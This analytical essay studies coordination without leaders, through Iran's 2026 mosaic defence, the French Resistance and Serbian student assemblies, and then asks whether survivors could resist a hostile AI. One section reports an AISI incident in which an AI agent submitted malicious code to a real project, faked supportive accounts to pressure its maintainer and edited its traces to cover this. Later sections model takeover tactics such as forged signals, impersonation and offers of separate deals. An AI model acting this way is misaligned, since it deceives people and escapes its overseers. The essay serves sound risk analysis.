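Suppose an action succeeds only if at least seven of ten groups act on the same day. If each group picks a day of the coming week at random, the chance that seven or more pick the same day is about 0.07 per cent. A focal point or an earlier agreement can settle the day, and the only doubt left is whether each group will turn up.

Suppose each group acts with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* groups act is C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* groups out of ten. The chance of success is the sum of these probabilities for *k* = 7, 8, 9 and 10.

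| Groups that act | Chance if *p* = 0.6 | Chance if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.5% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 12.1% | 19.4% |
| 9 | 4.0% | 38.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 34.9% |
| At least 7 | 38.2% | 98.7% |

If an agreed signal raises each group's probability of acting from 0.6 to 0.9, an action that would have failed more often than not succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. The gain is this large because average turnout rises from six groups, just below the threshold, to nine, well above it. Part of the signal's effect comes from common knowledge, since a hesitant group will be more willing to act if it expects the others to.

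The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the groups act or fail independently. A jammed transmitter, an informer who knows every group or news of a massacre would affect many groups at once. In the extreme case, all ten rely on one signal that fails one time in ten, so either all of them act or none do. Each group still acts with probability 0.9, but the action now succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, so it fails about eight times as often as before. A second signal that fails equally often, but for unrelated reasons, would bring the success rate back to 99 per cent.

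Unreliable groups, however, do better if either all of them act or none do. At a probability of 0.6, this arrangement succeeds 60 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for independent groups. Dependence is worst when every group waits to see whether the others have started. All of this assumes that the signal is genuine. An opponent who could forge it, as an AI might, could make the groups act on the wrong day.

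### Authority given in advance

Under pre-delegated authority, local units have permission in advance to act on general instructions if they hear nothing from the centre, so nobody has to send them a signal. For example, a new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, who is to open it only if an attack has wiped out the government.

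The commander first has to judge whether the government no longer exists or only the radio has failed. Whoever writes the instructions also has to decide how detailed to make them. Detailed instructions keep separate units consistent but fit few situations. Broad instructions fit more, but two sensible commanders may interpret them differently. Iran adopted broad instructions for a large part of its armed forces and had to use them in 2026.

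### Iran's mosaic defence

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces, announced its "mosaic defence" in 2005. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026) explains that Iranian officers had watched American forces overwhelm centralised governments within weeks by attacking their leaders. The Guards therefore reorganised into 31 commands. Each province has its own headquarters and chain of command, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. The commands also have their own intelligence and weapons, and can call up the Basij, a volunteer militia.

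American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister, the chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*. Within about a month, Israel's military counted more than 250 other senior officials killed, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* reports. On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the military's units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. Iran kept firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and energy sites in the Gulf, though more slowly by 9 March.

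The doctrine had helped Iran much less in June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Israel. Israel set out to kill the top commanders within 48 hours, and Iran's missile salvos grew weaker and less coordinated as the war went on. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) attributes this partly to chaos and vacant posts in the chain of command, although Israel had also destroyed many launchers. The 2025 attack took Iran by surprise, whereas in 2026 it could see American forces gathering and had time to prepare. If this is right, having the 31 commands for years was not enough, and Iran also had to get them ready to act alone.

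Continued firing is good evidence that the armed forces survived, but weaker evidence that they were following standing instructions, because surviving commanders could have been giving new orders. Sascha Bruchmann, a military analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, took the barrages as a sign that the command system still worked. Successors, often more militant, also replaced the leaders who were killed, which fits Jordan's finding that a bureaucracy helps a group replace its leaders. The doctrine is mainly meant to wear down an army that invades Iran, so an air war tested only part of it.

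Iran's case is also weak evidence of what a protest movement could do. The Guards have around 150,000 paid, trained troops organized by rank, and they started the war with depots full of weapons. Israel estimated that Iran had roughly 2,500 missiles. A provincial commander who lost touch with Tehran could still fire the weapons already on hand. Members of a movement rarely have a stockpile, and they can quit. Even an army's standing instructions lose much of their value as the missiles run out, and Bruchmann doubted that Iran could replace its missiles while its factories were under attack.

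### The price of acting alone

Early in the war Iranian weapons struck Oman, and Araghchi blamed units the government could not directly reach. Missiles and drones also hit hotels and shopping malls in the Gulf. Turkey intercepted an Iranian missile near its border on 4 March, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport. The head of Iran's armed forces denied responsibility for both. Analysts told RFE/RL that scattered command makes uncoordinated strikes and navigation errors more likely, and could lead to unintended escalation. A government might also blame isolated units for a strike it had ordered. Either way, Iran angered Gulf states that had been lobbying for peace talks.

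The terrorism researcher Colin Clarke expected the scattered units to be harder to find and destroy but less effective, because they would not "achieve critical mass". They resemble groups in the ten-group example that are all willing to act but cannot agree on a day. Clarke also thought that elite units would cope much better than inexperienced ones, which suggests that units given the same freedom would not all be able to use it equally well.

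Madison Rinder and Ariane Tabatabai, both former US defence officials, found no obvious paralysis after Khamenei's death, but concluded in *Will the War Change Iran's Way of War?* (2026) that the killings had made it harder for Iran's leaders to coordinate and make cohesive decisions. They single out the loss of Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, who could turn events on the battlefield into political strategy.

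Iran's partner militias had even looser arrangements. During the Gaza war they had met in Lebanon to agree on targets and timing. In March 2026 a source close to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, told The National that the militias now had a "shared understanding" in place of a central command room. Hezbollah went to war with Israel, but the Houthis in Yemen waited a month before joining. Rinder and Tabatabai conclude that these groups have interests of their own and would not, or could not, put Iran's first.

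Something similar had happened after an American strike in 2020 killed General Qassem Soleimani, who ran Iran's dealings with the militias. His successor handed more control to the militias in Iraq. They kept operating, but the network fragmented and they became less responsive to Tehran. A shared understanding may be enough for allies to agree on who the enemy is, but each still has to decide when to join the fight and has reasons to let the others go first.

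### Whether Iran could make peace

Iran could still negotiate. In April 2026, twelve of the thirteen members of its Supreme National Security Council, including senior figures in the Guards and the regular military, approved a ceasefire with the United States, according to Ynet's *United at the front, divided at home* (2026). The ceasefire later collapsed, but in June the two countries signed a memorandum meant to end the war. They then agreed to stop attacking each other and to let ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz, a US official told RFE/RL (*US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*).

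In July Iranian forces fired on three commercial ships in the strait and set a Qatari gas tanker on fire. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had negotiated the memorandum, called the commander of the Guards to demand an explanation. The commander said he had neither authorised the attack nor known about it. The security council had not known either. By the next morning American aircraft were bombing Iran again. Iranian investigators traced the decision to Hossein Taeb, a hard-line intelligence figure who had opposed the deal from the start. This account is from Ynet's *Shadowy Iran security chief resurfaces to sabotage US deal* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report based largely on anonymous Iranian officials.

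Some of those officials may have wanted to blame their rivals. If they were right, a faction near the top ordered the July attack, so it was not the work of a provincial commander following old instructions. But the February strikes had helped make the attack possible. Only the supreme leader could settle such a dispute, and Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, was in hiding after reportedly being wounded in the attack that killed his father. Iran could still fire missiles after the old leader's death, but with both camps claiming Mojtaba's support, it was less able to keep a promise.

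The Americans may also have contributed to the failure, since Iranians complained that commitments in the June memorandum had not materialised. By September a spokesman for the Guards said that Iran had hardened its terms, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran 'toughened' conditions for ending war after US deal collapse* (2026). The Korea Times' *Iran says in 'intensive' negotiations with US to avert war* (2026) reports that in early November Iran said it could reopen the strait within two days if the United States met its conditions. That offer implies that the government could control its forces, but nobody has tested whether it can. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks on 23 November as stalled, with both sides still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war.

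Pezeshkian was in much the same position as Occupy's representatives when they promised less drumming, though far more was at stake. Iran's surviving institutions could choose a negotiator and approve a deal, but they could not make every armed faction honour it.

### The French Resistance after Jean Moulin

The French Resistance came closer to combining survivability with strategic capacity by creating a central body that could make decisions. By 1943 France had many resistance movements, which distrusted one another and often distrusted General Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French abroad. De Gaulle's delegate, Jean Moulin, persuaded them to form a National Council of the Resistance. It first met in Paris on 27 May 1943, with representatives of eight movements, six political parties or tendencies and two trade union confederations. The member organisations kept their own leaders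 and networks.

German police arrested Moulin near Lyon on 21 June, less than four weeks later, and he died in July after torture. The council survived and chose Georges Bidault, a Christian democrat, as its chairman. Moulin had been both the council's chairman and de Gaulle's delegate. After his death different people held the two posts, so one arrest could no longer leave both vacant. Full meetings were so dangerous that a bureau of five did most of the council's work, with each member representing several organisations.

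Moulin's death weakened the ties he had built. That summer, leaders of the movements set up their own central committee, partly to escape control from London. But in March 1944, after months of argument, the council unanimously adopted a programme. The first part dealt with fighting the occupiers, and the second with what France should do after liberation, including social security and public ownership of energy, insurance and the large banks. French governments put much of it into law between 1944 and 1946. Even after losing its founder, the council set new aims that communists, Catholics and conservatives could all accept, whereas Occupy and the Tahrir Square protesters never managed to agree on new aims.

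The council had advantages they lacked. Its parties and unions were older than the occupation and had experienced officials. De Gaulle's organisation supplied money, radio links and a claim to be the legitimate government. Allied armies did most of the fighting that drove the Germans out, and the reforms after the war needed the votes of parties that had won elections. The council also never fully commanded the armed groups. But its history shows that a federation can replace its leader without starting over if its members still accept the procedure for choosing a new one.

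### Serbia's assemblies and their rulebook

The Serbian students chose not to have a leader, and put much of their effort into procedure before they needed it. *From plenums to parliament* (Zarris, 2026) describes the Directive, a rulebook the movement drew up in April 2025, a year and a half before the election. Belgrade's student assemblies voted 29 to 5 to demand an early election, but only 23 to 9 to run their own list of candidates. The majority did not want the opponents to leave, and strict limits on who could stand were meant to reassure them that the movement would not become an ordinary party.

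Current students, former members of the ruling coalition's parties and former officials of opposition parties in parliament could not be candidates. Each university city received a share of the places based on its number of students. In August 2026 the assemblies challenged 99 of more than 300 potential candidates, and in September they removed 38 candidates and substitutes. The best known was Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, whom many had expected to lead the list. Of 85 assemblies, 43 voted to remove him, the smallest possible majority. The assembly that had proposed the voting rule wanted him to stay.

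The rejected candidates all stepped aside, although the rulebook has no legal force and nobody could have made them go. The vote on Đokić took place on 6 September, three weeks before Vučić resigned as president, so the students had settled their list by the time the campaign began. The forums in Gezi Park had tried to reach a joint decision in one night without an agreed way of combining their answers, whereas Serbia's assemblies had agreed on one in advance. Freeman might have noted, though, that influential students had drafted the rules in small, trusted circles.

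Good rules helped the Student List win in October. Its alliance with an academic elite that had stayed fairly independent of Vučić also helped, Atanasovski argues in *A victory for student populism* (2026). On 17 November the list's representatives took 140 of the 250 seats in parliament, enough to govern alone, according to The Citizen's *Serbia's students enter parliament after historic election* (2026).

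The rulebook is much less help with governing. In June 2025 the assemblies agreed in principle to limit their members of parliament to 16 to 18 months in office, but they later dropped the limit in a vote so close that a dispute over late ballots lasted until September. Candidates accept only "moral and political" responsibility to the movement. Under Serbian law, a seat belongs to the person who holds it, and the Constitutional Court has struck down the undated resignation letters that parties once used to control local councillors. The assemblies can therefore shame but not dismiss a member of parliament who defies them.

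The student movement was still choosing people for the top posts in November, according to *Studentski pokret i dalje odlučuje na plenumima oko kandidata za funkcije* (2026), which also asked whether the system could last in power. Oslobođenje's *Četvero poslanika Studentske liste u trci za mandatara Vlade Srbije* (2026) reported that on 4 December the movement had a shortlist of four members of parliament for prime minister and promised a name within seven to ten days. Three days later, it answered public criticism of the delay by saying that it was consulting the whole movement and had used less than a third of the 90 days the constitution allows, according to Federalna's *Studentski pokret o formiranju Vlade Srbije* (2026). It was also campaigning for the presidential election.

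Six weeks without a prime minister is not unusual after an election, because ordinary parties often take longer than that to form a coalition. But a government will sometimes have only hours to respond to a bank failure or a flood, and 85 assemblies cannot debate each response. The assemblies will have to let ministers act first and judge them afterwards. Their rules for selecting candidates did not cover this kind of pre-delegated authority.

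### When events outrun the plan

The French Resistance discovered the same gap in June 1944, just after carrying out a prior plan very well. Groups across France had instructions to cut railways and telephone lines when the Allies landed. Each listened to the BBC for its own prearranged phrase, which would mean nothing to anyone else. The BBC broadcast the signals for action on the evening of 5 June. Histories commonly report that the groups made 950 of 1,050 planned railway cuts that night. German intelligence had learned the meaning of one signal, a line from a poem by Paul Verlaine, and alerted an army near Calais but not the one defending Normandy.

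The Allies had sent the signals to the whole country, partly to hide where the main landing was. Many fighters far from Normandy took them as the start of a general uprising. They came into the open and waited for weapons, but the Allies could not deliver enough. In Tulle, in central France, resisters seized most of the town, but German troops retook it and hanged 99 people on 9 June. The next day General Marie-Pierre Kœnig, who commanded the Resistance's forces from London, ordered the fighters to hold back guerrilla activity as far as possible and break off contact with the enemy.

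The plan had covered the first night. By the following week the groups needed somebody who knew the weapons were not coming, had the authority to change their instructions and could reach them in time. Iran's provincial commands faced a similar limit. They could keep firing under their prewar instructions, but those instructions could not include the terms of a ceasefire nobody had yet offered.

Planners can write alternatives into the plan, but these multiply quickly. Ten uncertainties with two possible outcomes each produce 1,024 combinations, and the most important event may not be among the ten. It is more practical to agree on who may change the plan, who takes over if that person dies, and how the others will recognise a genuine change. Planners can also set a date on which the old instructions lapse, so that units do not keep fighting after the war has ended. A lapse date can at least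 make units stop, but getting them to do something new requires that a few of the people with authority survive, find a way to reach the rest, and still have their trust.

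## Could survivors identify an attacking AI and agree on a response?

The French Resistance and Iran's provincial commands knew who their enemy was. People who survived an attack by a misaligned AI might not, and the attacker might be able to read or forge their messages. The hopeful view, that survivors could still take coherent action, rests on four premises:

1. Many people survive.
2. They learn who the attacker is.
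3. They can exchange messages they have good reason to trust.
4. They agree on an aim and keep to it.

The argument depends on all four claims, so it can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. If each claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 66 per cent. Nobody can measure the real probabilities, so these figures only show how quickly moderate doubts add up. They also don't cover whether united action would influence an AI.

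### Staying alive

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try to. The lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to the whole species, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by looking at how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

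The team concluded that even a war with all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive. It could not rule out extinction through disease or extreme global warming, but judged that either would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident. The team thought an AI could succeed only if it adopted extinction as an objective, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help it, hid what it was doing, and kept working after human society had begun to collapse.

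This makes it fairly likely that some people would survive even a determined attack. But the study looked at whether people would stay alive, not whether they could act together, and the team deliberately left out disasters that end in the collapse of society. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000. Spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, that is about one person for every 170 square kilometres. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, but even 800,000 survivors would have to find one another before they could act together.

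The isolation that protects people may also cut them off from other survivors. Vermeer expects some communities to isolate themselves during a pandemic that threatened the species, which would make them the hardest to kill. The survivors would then include many of the people with the fewest links to anyone else. Baran would have counted most of them as lost under his measure of survivability.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) allows for this by separating extinction from two other outcomes. One is a collapse from which civilisation can never recover. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over the long-term future. Humanity could avoid extinction and still suffer either of these. Survivors might also face further attacks, since an AI that had already taken control would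 have no need to hurry.

### Learning who the attacker is

RAND also ran an exercise about a crisis in which nobody at first knows who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

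The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack on machines and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. The players did not know who was responsible and had to recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents did not communicate.

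The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed, above all in how they wanted to treat China.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
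| A rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop the AI from spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly send forces to confront China while asking it to cooperate closely on shutting down networks. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, and players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures. They found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Survivors could likewise begin to protect themselves before they knew who had attacked them, but they would need to know before choosing whom to fight or ask for help.

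Players still disagreed once they had the answer. In the second turn, players in all four runs thought that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital, but they also feared that China and others might take advantage of the crisis, and wanted ways to deter them. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some players thought civilians might help by destroying machines that the AI could use, while others thought this would wreck equipment needed for recovery. They did not settle the question. Many players doubted that any response could be effective once the agents had spread so far.

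The exercise is better evidence of how much depends on identifying the attacker than of how often people would misidentify it. There were few players, and all played American officials, so nobody played China. The script was fixed, apart from small changes between runs, and revealed the attacker after a week whatever the players did. The players also had a working government, with intelligence briefings and staff. Survivors of the kind of attack considered here might have none of these.

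In one way, though, a wrong guess would be less dangerous for scattered survivors, because they would have no fleet to send to the Taiwan Strait. They could also identify the AI easily if it acted openly, for example by issuing orders in its own name. Identification would be difficult if the AI stayed hidden or planted evidence against somebody else. A clue would then be useful only if the real attacker would have found it hard to fake, like the leap of Tufekci's gazelle.

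Separate groups also have to reach the same answer. Suppose that each of ten groups has an 80 per cent chance of identifying the attacker correctly, independently of the others. Seven groups might be enough for the joint action described in the last section, and there is an 88 per cent chance that at least seven will be right. But the chance that all ten will be right is only 11 per cent, and a group that is wrong may attack one of the others.

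Even survivors who knew the attacker was an AI might not agree on a response. At least some players in every run thought defending against AI attacks would require AI. Survivors who wanted to use other AI systems would have to work out which ones the attacker controlled, and groups that reached different answers might refuse to work together.

### Trusting the messages

Leaderless movements often make decisions in groups that strangers can join, as protesters did with Telegram polls in Hong Kong and a Discord poll in Nepal. Police can infiltrate these groups but have a limited number of officers, while an AI could run thousands of accounts at once.

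In July 2026, a model tried something similar on a small scale while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In an October account of the most serious case, AISI (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected to the test. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but it also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had to approve the code. These accounts posted endorsements that made the change look popular with the project's community, according to the news site The Record. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

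The attempt failed because a human maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it. AISI investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases. The maintainer had recognised authority to refuse, so fake supporters could apply pressure but could not outvote them. Most leaderless movements have no one with that authority, and a crowd of fake accounts can win an open poll.

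The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found actions outside the scope of the test in 10 runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figures. Mythos 5 was trying to complete a task, not to attack humanity. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

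It is also unclear how far the model understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations to find out. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less marked results in models from other companies. The incident is therefore good evidence that current models can invent supporters to influence a stranger, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do it elsewhere.

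In the same incident, one AI agent left public messages offering to work with any others attempting the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. The agents had no leader or earlier agreement, but they had the same task and could search the same websites. Human survivors might find it harder to coordinate this way, because they would need to hide such messages from the AI.

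An AI that could send enough messages might not need to imitate anyone well. Suppose survivors send 100 genuine messages in a day and an AI sends 10,000 false ones. A reader who judges 95 per cent of each kind correctly will accept 95 genuine messages and 500 false ones, so about 84 per cent of the accepted messages will be false. More accurate checking would help, but the AI can easily send more messages, while the survivors have to check every one.

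Survivors could protect themselves by relying on people they already knew, meeting in person, or using passwords exchanged before the attack. Checks on strangers are less reliable, as Hong Kong's protesters learned when undercover police posed as drivers. Players in one run of RAND's exercise thought the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and wanted a separate, secure system. All these precautions limit how many people a group can reach, and most make messages slower. They are better suited to a federation of groups whose delegates know one another than to a crowd of strangers who met online.

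### How far an AI could persuade survivors

An AI might talk to survivors and try to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how well current models do this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion about 14 points further than a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8 points, even though they had picked the topics and researched them in advance. In the last experiment, people received a £1 bonus and were asked to donate some of it to a children's charity. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and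 professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it could supply. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI that could reach survivors only through slow channels might therefore lose much of its advantage. But people in the study were very poor at recognising false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no connection with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

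AI seems much less persuasive when people have not chosen to argue with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. Some used a version that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which shifted their opinions by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their opinions by 21 points.

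The two studies are consistent with each other. Hackenburg's participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and an AI cannot make people outside a study give it that much attention. AI's effect had also fallen from about 13 points to 2 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive outside the laboratory as inside it, campaigns and intelligence agencies should already be getting visible results from it, and that there is no evidence of this.

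Survivors might also be harder to persuade than people in these experiments because they would know that the AI was hostile. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning that companies or others can instruct chatbots to persuade people made participants less susceptible. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a stronger warning that showed people the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before they began. This reduced the chatbot's influence on all 60 policy issues in the study, whereas a label had a small effect.

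Such warnings help only when people know which messages come from the AI. None of these studies tested an AI that posed as a friend or relative, threatened people, or offered them food. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers and that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. An AI could therefore do more harm by impersonating people's friends and relatives than by arguing with them.

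An AI could also disrupt cooperation by making groups doubt their signals, without changing what anyone wants. In the earlier example of ten groups, an agreed signal turned an action that would probably have failed into one that almost always succeeded. If the groups doubted that the signal was genuine, they could lose all of that gain.

### Whether a common enemy unites people

The best argument that survivors would agree comes from a reader's reply to Holden Karnofsky, who has written about whether AIs could defeat humanity. Karnofsky doubted that warning signs alone would enable people to stop an AI takeover. He observed that in civil wars and revolutions, people can move from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. The reader replied that people should turn against an AI just as quickly. The reader added that they should stay united more easily than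 rebels do, because a takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, whereas a civil war involves many competing interests.

The argument has some force. Many of the movements described earlier split over what should replace the old government, but survivors would not need to agree on what sort of society they wanted before trying to stop the attack. Egypt's secular left and its Islamists wanted different kinds of government, but both would presumably have preferred either kind to rule by a hostile AI.

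Still, people who share an enemy do not always agree on how to respond to it. The French movements faced a brutal occupier but distrusted one another until Moulin brought them together. In the colour-matching games run by Kearns and colleagues, everyone had a strong interest in agreeing, but about a third of the games ended without agreement. Survivors would have to decide which group should take the greatest risks and which should give up its food or fuel, and these decisions would matter far more to them than the few dollars at stake in the games.

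The reader who made the argument did not think it a strong objection to Karnofsky, because humanity's record of coordinating on global problems is far from perfect. That record does include the eradication of smallpox, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War. But the smallpox campaign had functioning governments, an international health organisation and more than a decade to work. An attacking AI could also offer some countries better terms than others, which a virus cannot do.

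An AI could offer surviving groups separate deals, which would give them the competing interests that the common-threat argument says they lack. Suppose ten groups can defeat an AI only if at least seven of them hold out. Each group values a joint victory at 100 and a defeat at 0. The AI offers any group a deal worth 30 if it stops resisting, whatever the others do. A group should then hold out only if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that at least six of the other nine will too. If it expects each of them to hold out independently with probability 0.9, that chance is about 99 per cent, and it should refuse the deal. At a probability of 0.5, the chance falls to about 25 per cent, and it should accept.

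In both cases every group would prefer a joint victory, but the outcome depends on what the groups expect of one another, and four defections are enough to defeat the rest. The AI could also make better offers to the groups it most wanted to win over, or make its first offers to those with the least food.

States have broken stronger agreements than scattered survivors could make. In March 1940 Britain and France publicly promised that neither would make a separate peace with Germany. In June the German army entered Paris, and a new French government signed an armistice. Its leaders thought the war was lost and hoped to get better terms by stopping early. De Gaulle and others went on fighting, so the armistice divided the French and separated them from the British.

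An AI would also have a commitment problem, because a group that had given up its weapons and abandoned its allies could not force the AI to keep its promises. Survivors would therefore have good reason to reject an offer of lasting safety. The problem matters less when the AI can carry out its offer at once, such as by trading medicine for information about another group.

If several AIs were competing, different groups might make deals with different ones. The reader who replied to Karnofsky thought fierce competition between AIs could at least give people time to react. Karnofsky was unsure whether AIs would have common goals, but saw a reasonable chance that AIs built by very similar methods would cooperate more easily with one another than with humans.

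Groups that kept in touch could make separate deals less likely by agreeing to report every offer to the others. A group that heard its neighbours had refused would have more reason to hold out. The Kenyan organisers followed a similar principle when they published their accounts. But an AI that could forge messages could also forge these reports and make a loyal group look as if it had accepted a deal.

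## Would human cooperation still give leverage over an AI?

Survivors who trusted one another and agreed on an aim would still need leverage, the ability to make an opponent change its conduct by harming it or withholding what it needs. Protesters usually have leverage because their opponents need people. California's growers needed workers to pick their grapes, and Madagascar's president needed soldiers who would obey. An AI might need far fewer people, and eventually perhaps none.

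### Why withdrawing cooperation works

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990), the American political scientist Gene Sharp observes that rulers get their power from other people. A president cannot personally collect taxes, run the railways and arrest demonstrators. Sharp lists six sources of a ruler's power, all of which people can restrict by refusing to help: authority, meaning people's belief that the ruler has a right to command; the number of people who cooperate; their skills and knowledge; habits and beliefs that favour obedience; material resources, such as money and transport; and the means of punishment.

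Rulers can punish those who refuse, but police officers and soldiers have to carry out the punishments, and they may refuse too. Violence against peaceful protesters can disturb the people who inflict or watch it, making such refusals more likely, which Sharp calls "political jiu-jitsu". If enough people refuse for long enough, the rulers may make concessions because they see no better choice, or strikes and mutinies may force them to give way. In the extreme case, their power dissolves so completely that "no coherent body remains, even to accept defeat."

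Widespread discontent is not enough to give people leverage. Sharp warns that if the rulers are united and the majority has no organisations of its own, the rulers can deal with people "one by one". Unions, churches, villages and parties matter because their members can withhold their cooperation together. The theory does not require a single leader over all these groups, so it could apply to a decentralised resistance, though not to a crowd of isolated individuals.

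Part of the theory fails against an AI, as a machine guarding a data centre has no relatives in the crowd and will not desert out of shame. Sharp notes that a foreign occupier poses a different problem from a home-grown ruler, because most of its administrators and troops come from elsewhere. An AI could be like an occupier whose own administrators and troops are all machines. However, withholding labour, skills and materials does not depend on changing anyone's mind, since a power station will eventually fail if nobody maintains it.

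### Losing leverage before any attack

People could lose this kind of leverage without an AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and policed the streets, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens and could detect and stop unrest before it grew. This could happen without any plot against humanity, as firms and governments each replaced people with AI because it was cheaper or better.

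The paper compares such governments to those that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so institutions that are already strong may survive a fall in the state's dependence on its people. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs its citizens to work and to serve in the army.

Survivors of an attack would have whatever leverage this process had left them. An AI that could choose when to attack would have a reason to wait until it needed fewer people, so survivors would probably have less leverage than people have today. It might still attack early if it thought its makers might soon shut it down, or if it misjudged its own needs. An early attack might kill workers the AI could not replace.

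### How many people an AI needs

Nobody has properly counted the people AI depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, meaning that if every human died, AI systems could maintain their power plants, chip factories and robots and keep multiplying. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates this with Cotra, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10 per cent and guesses it will take about 50 years.

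Lee's doubts are mostly about the physical world. Robots still handle objects clumsily, and one that needs a worn elbow motor repaired at the factory every week can't replace a human body. Much knowledge also exists only in workers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

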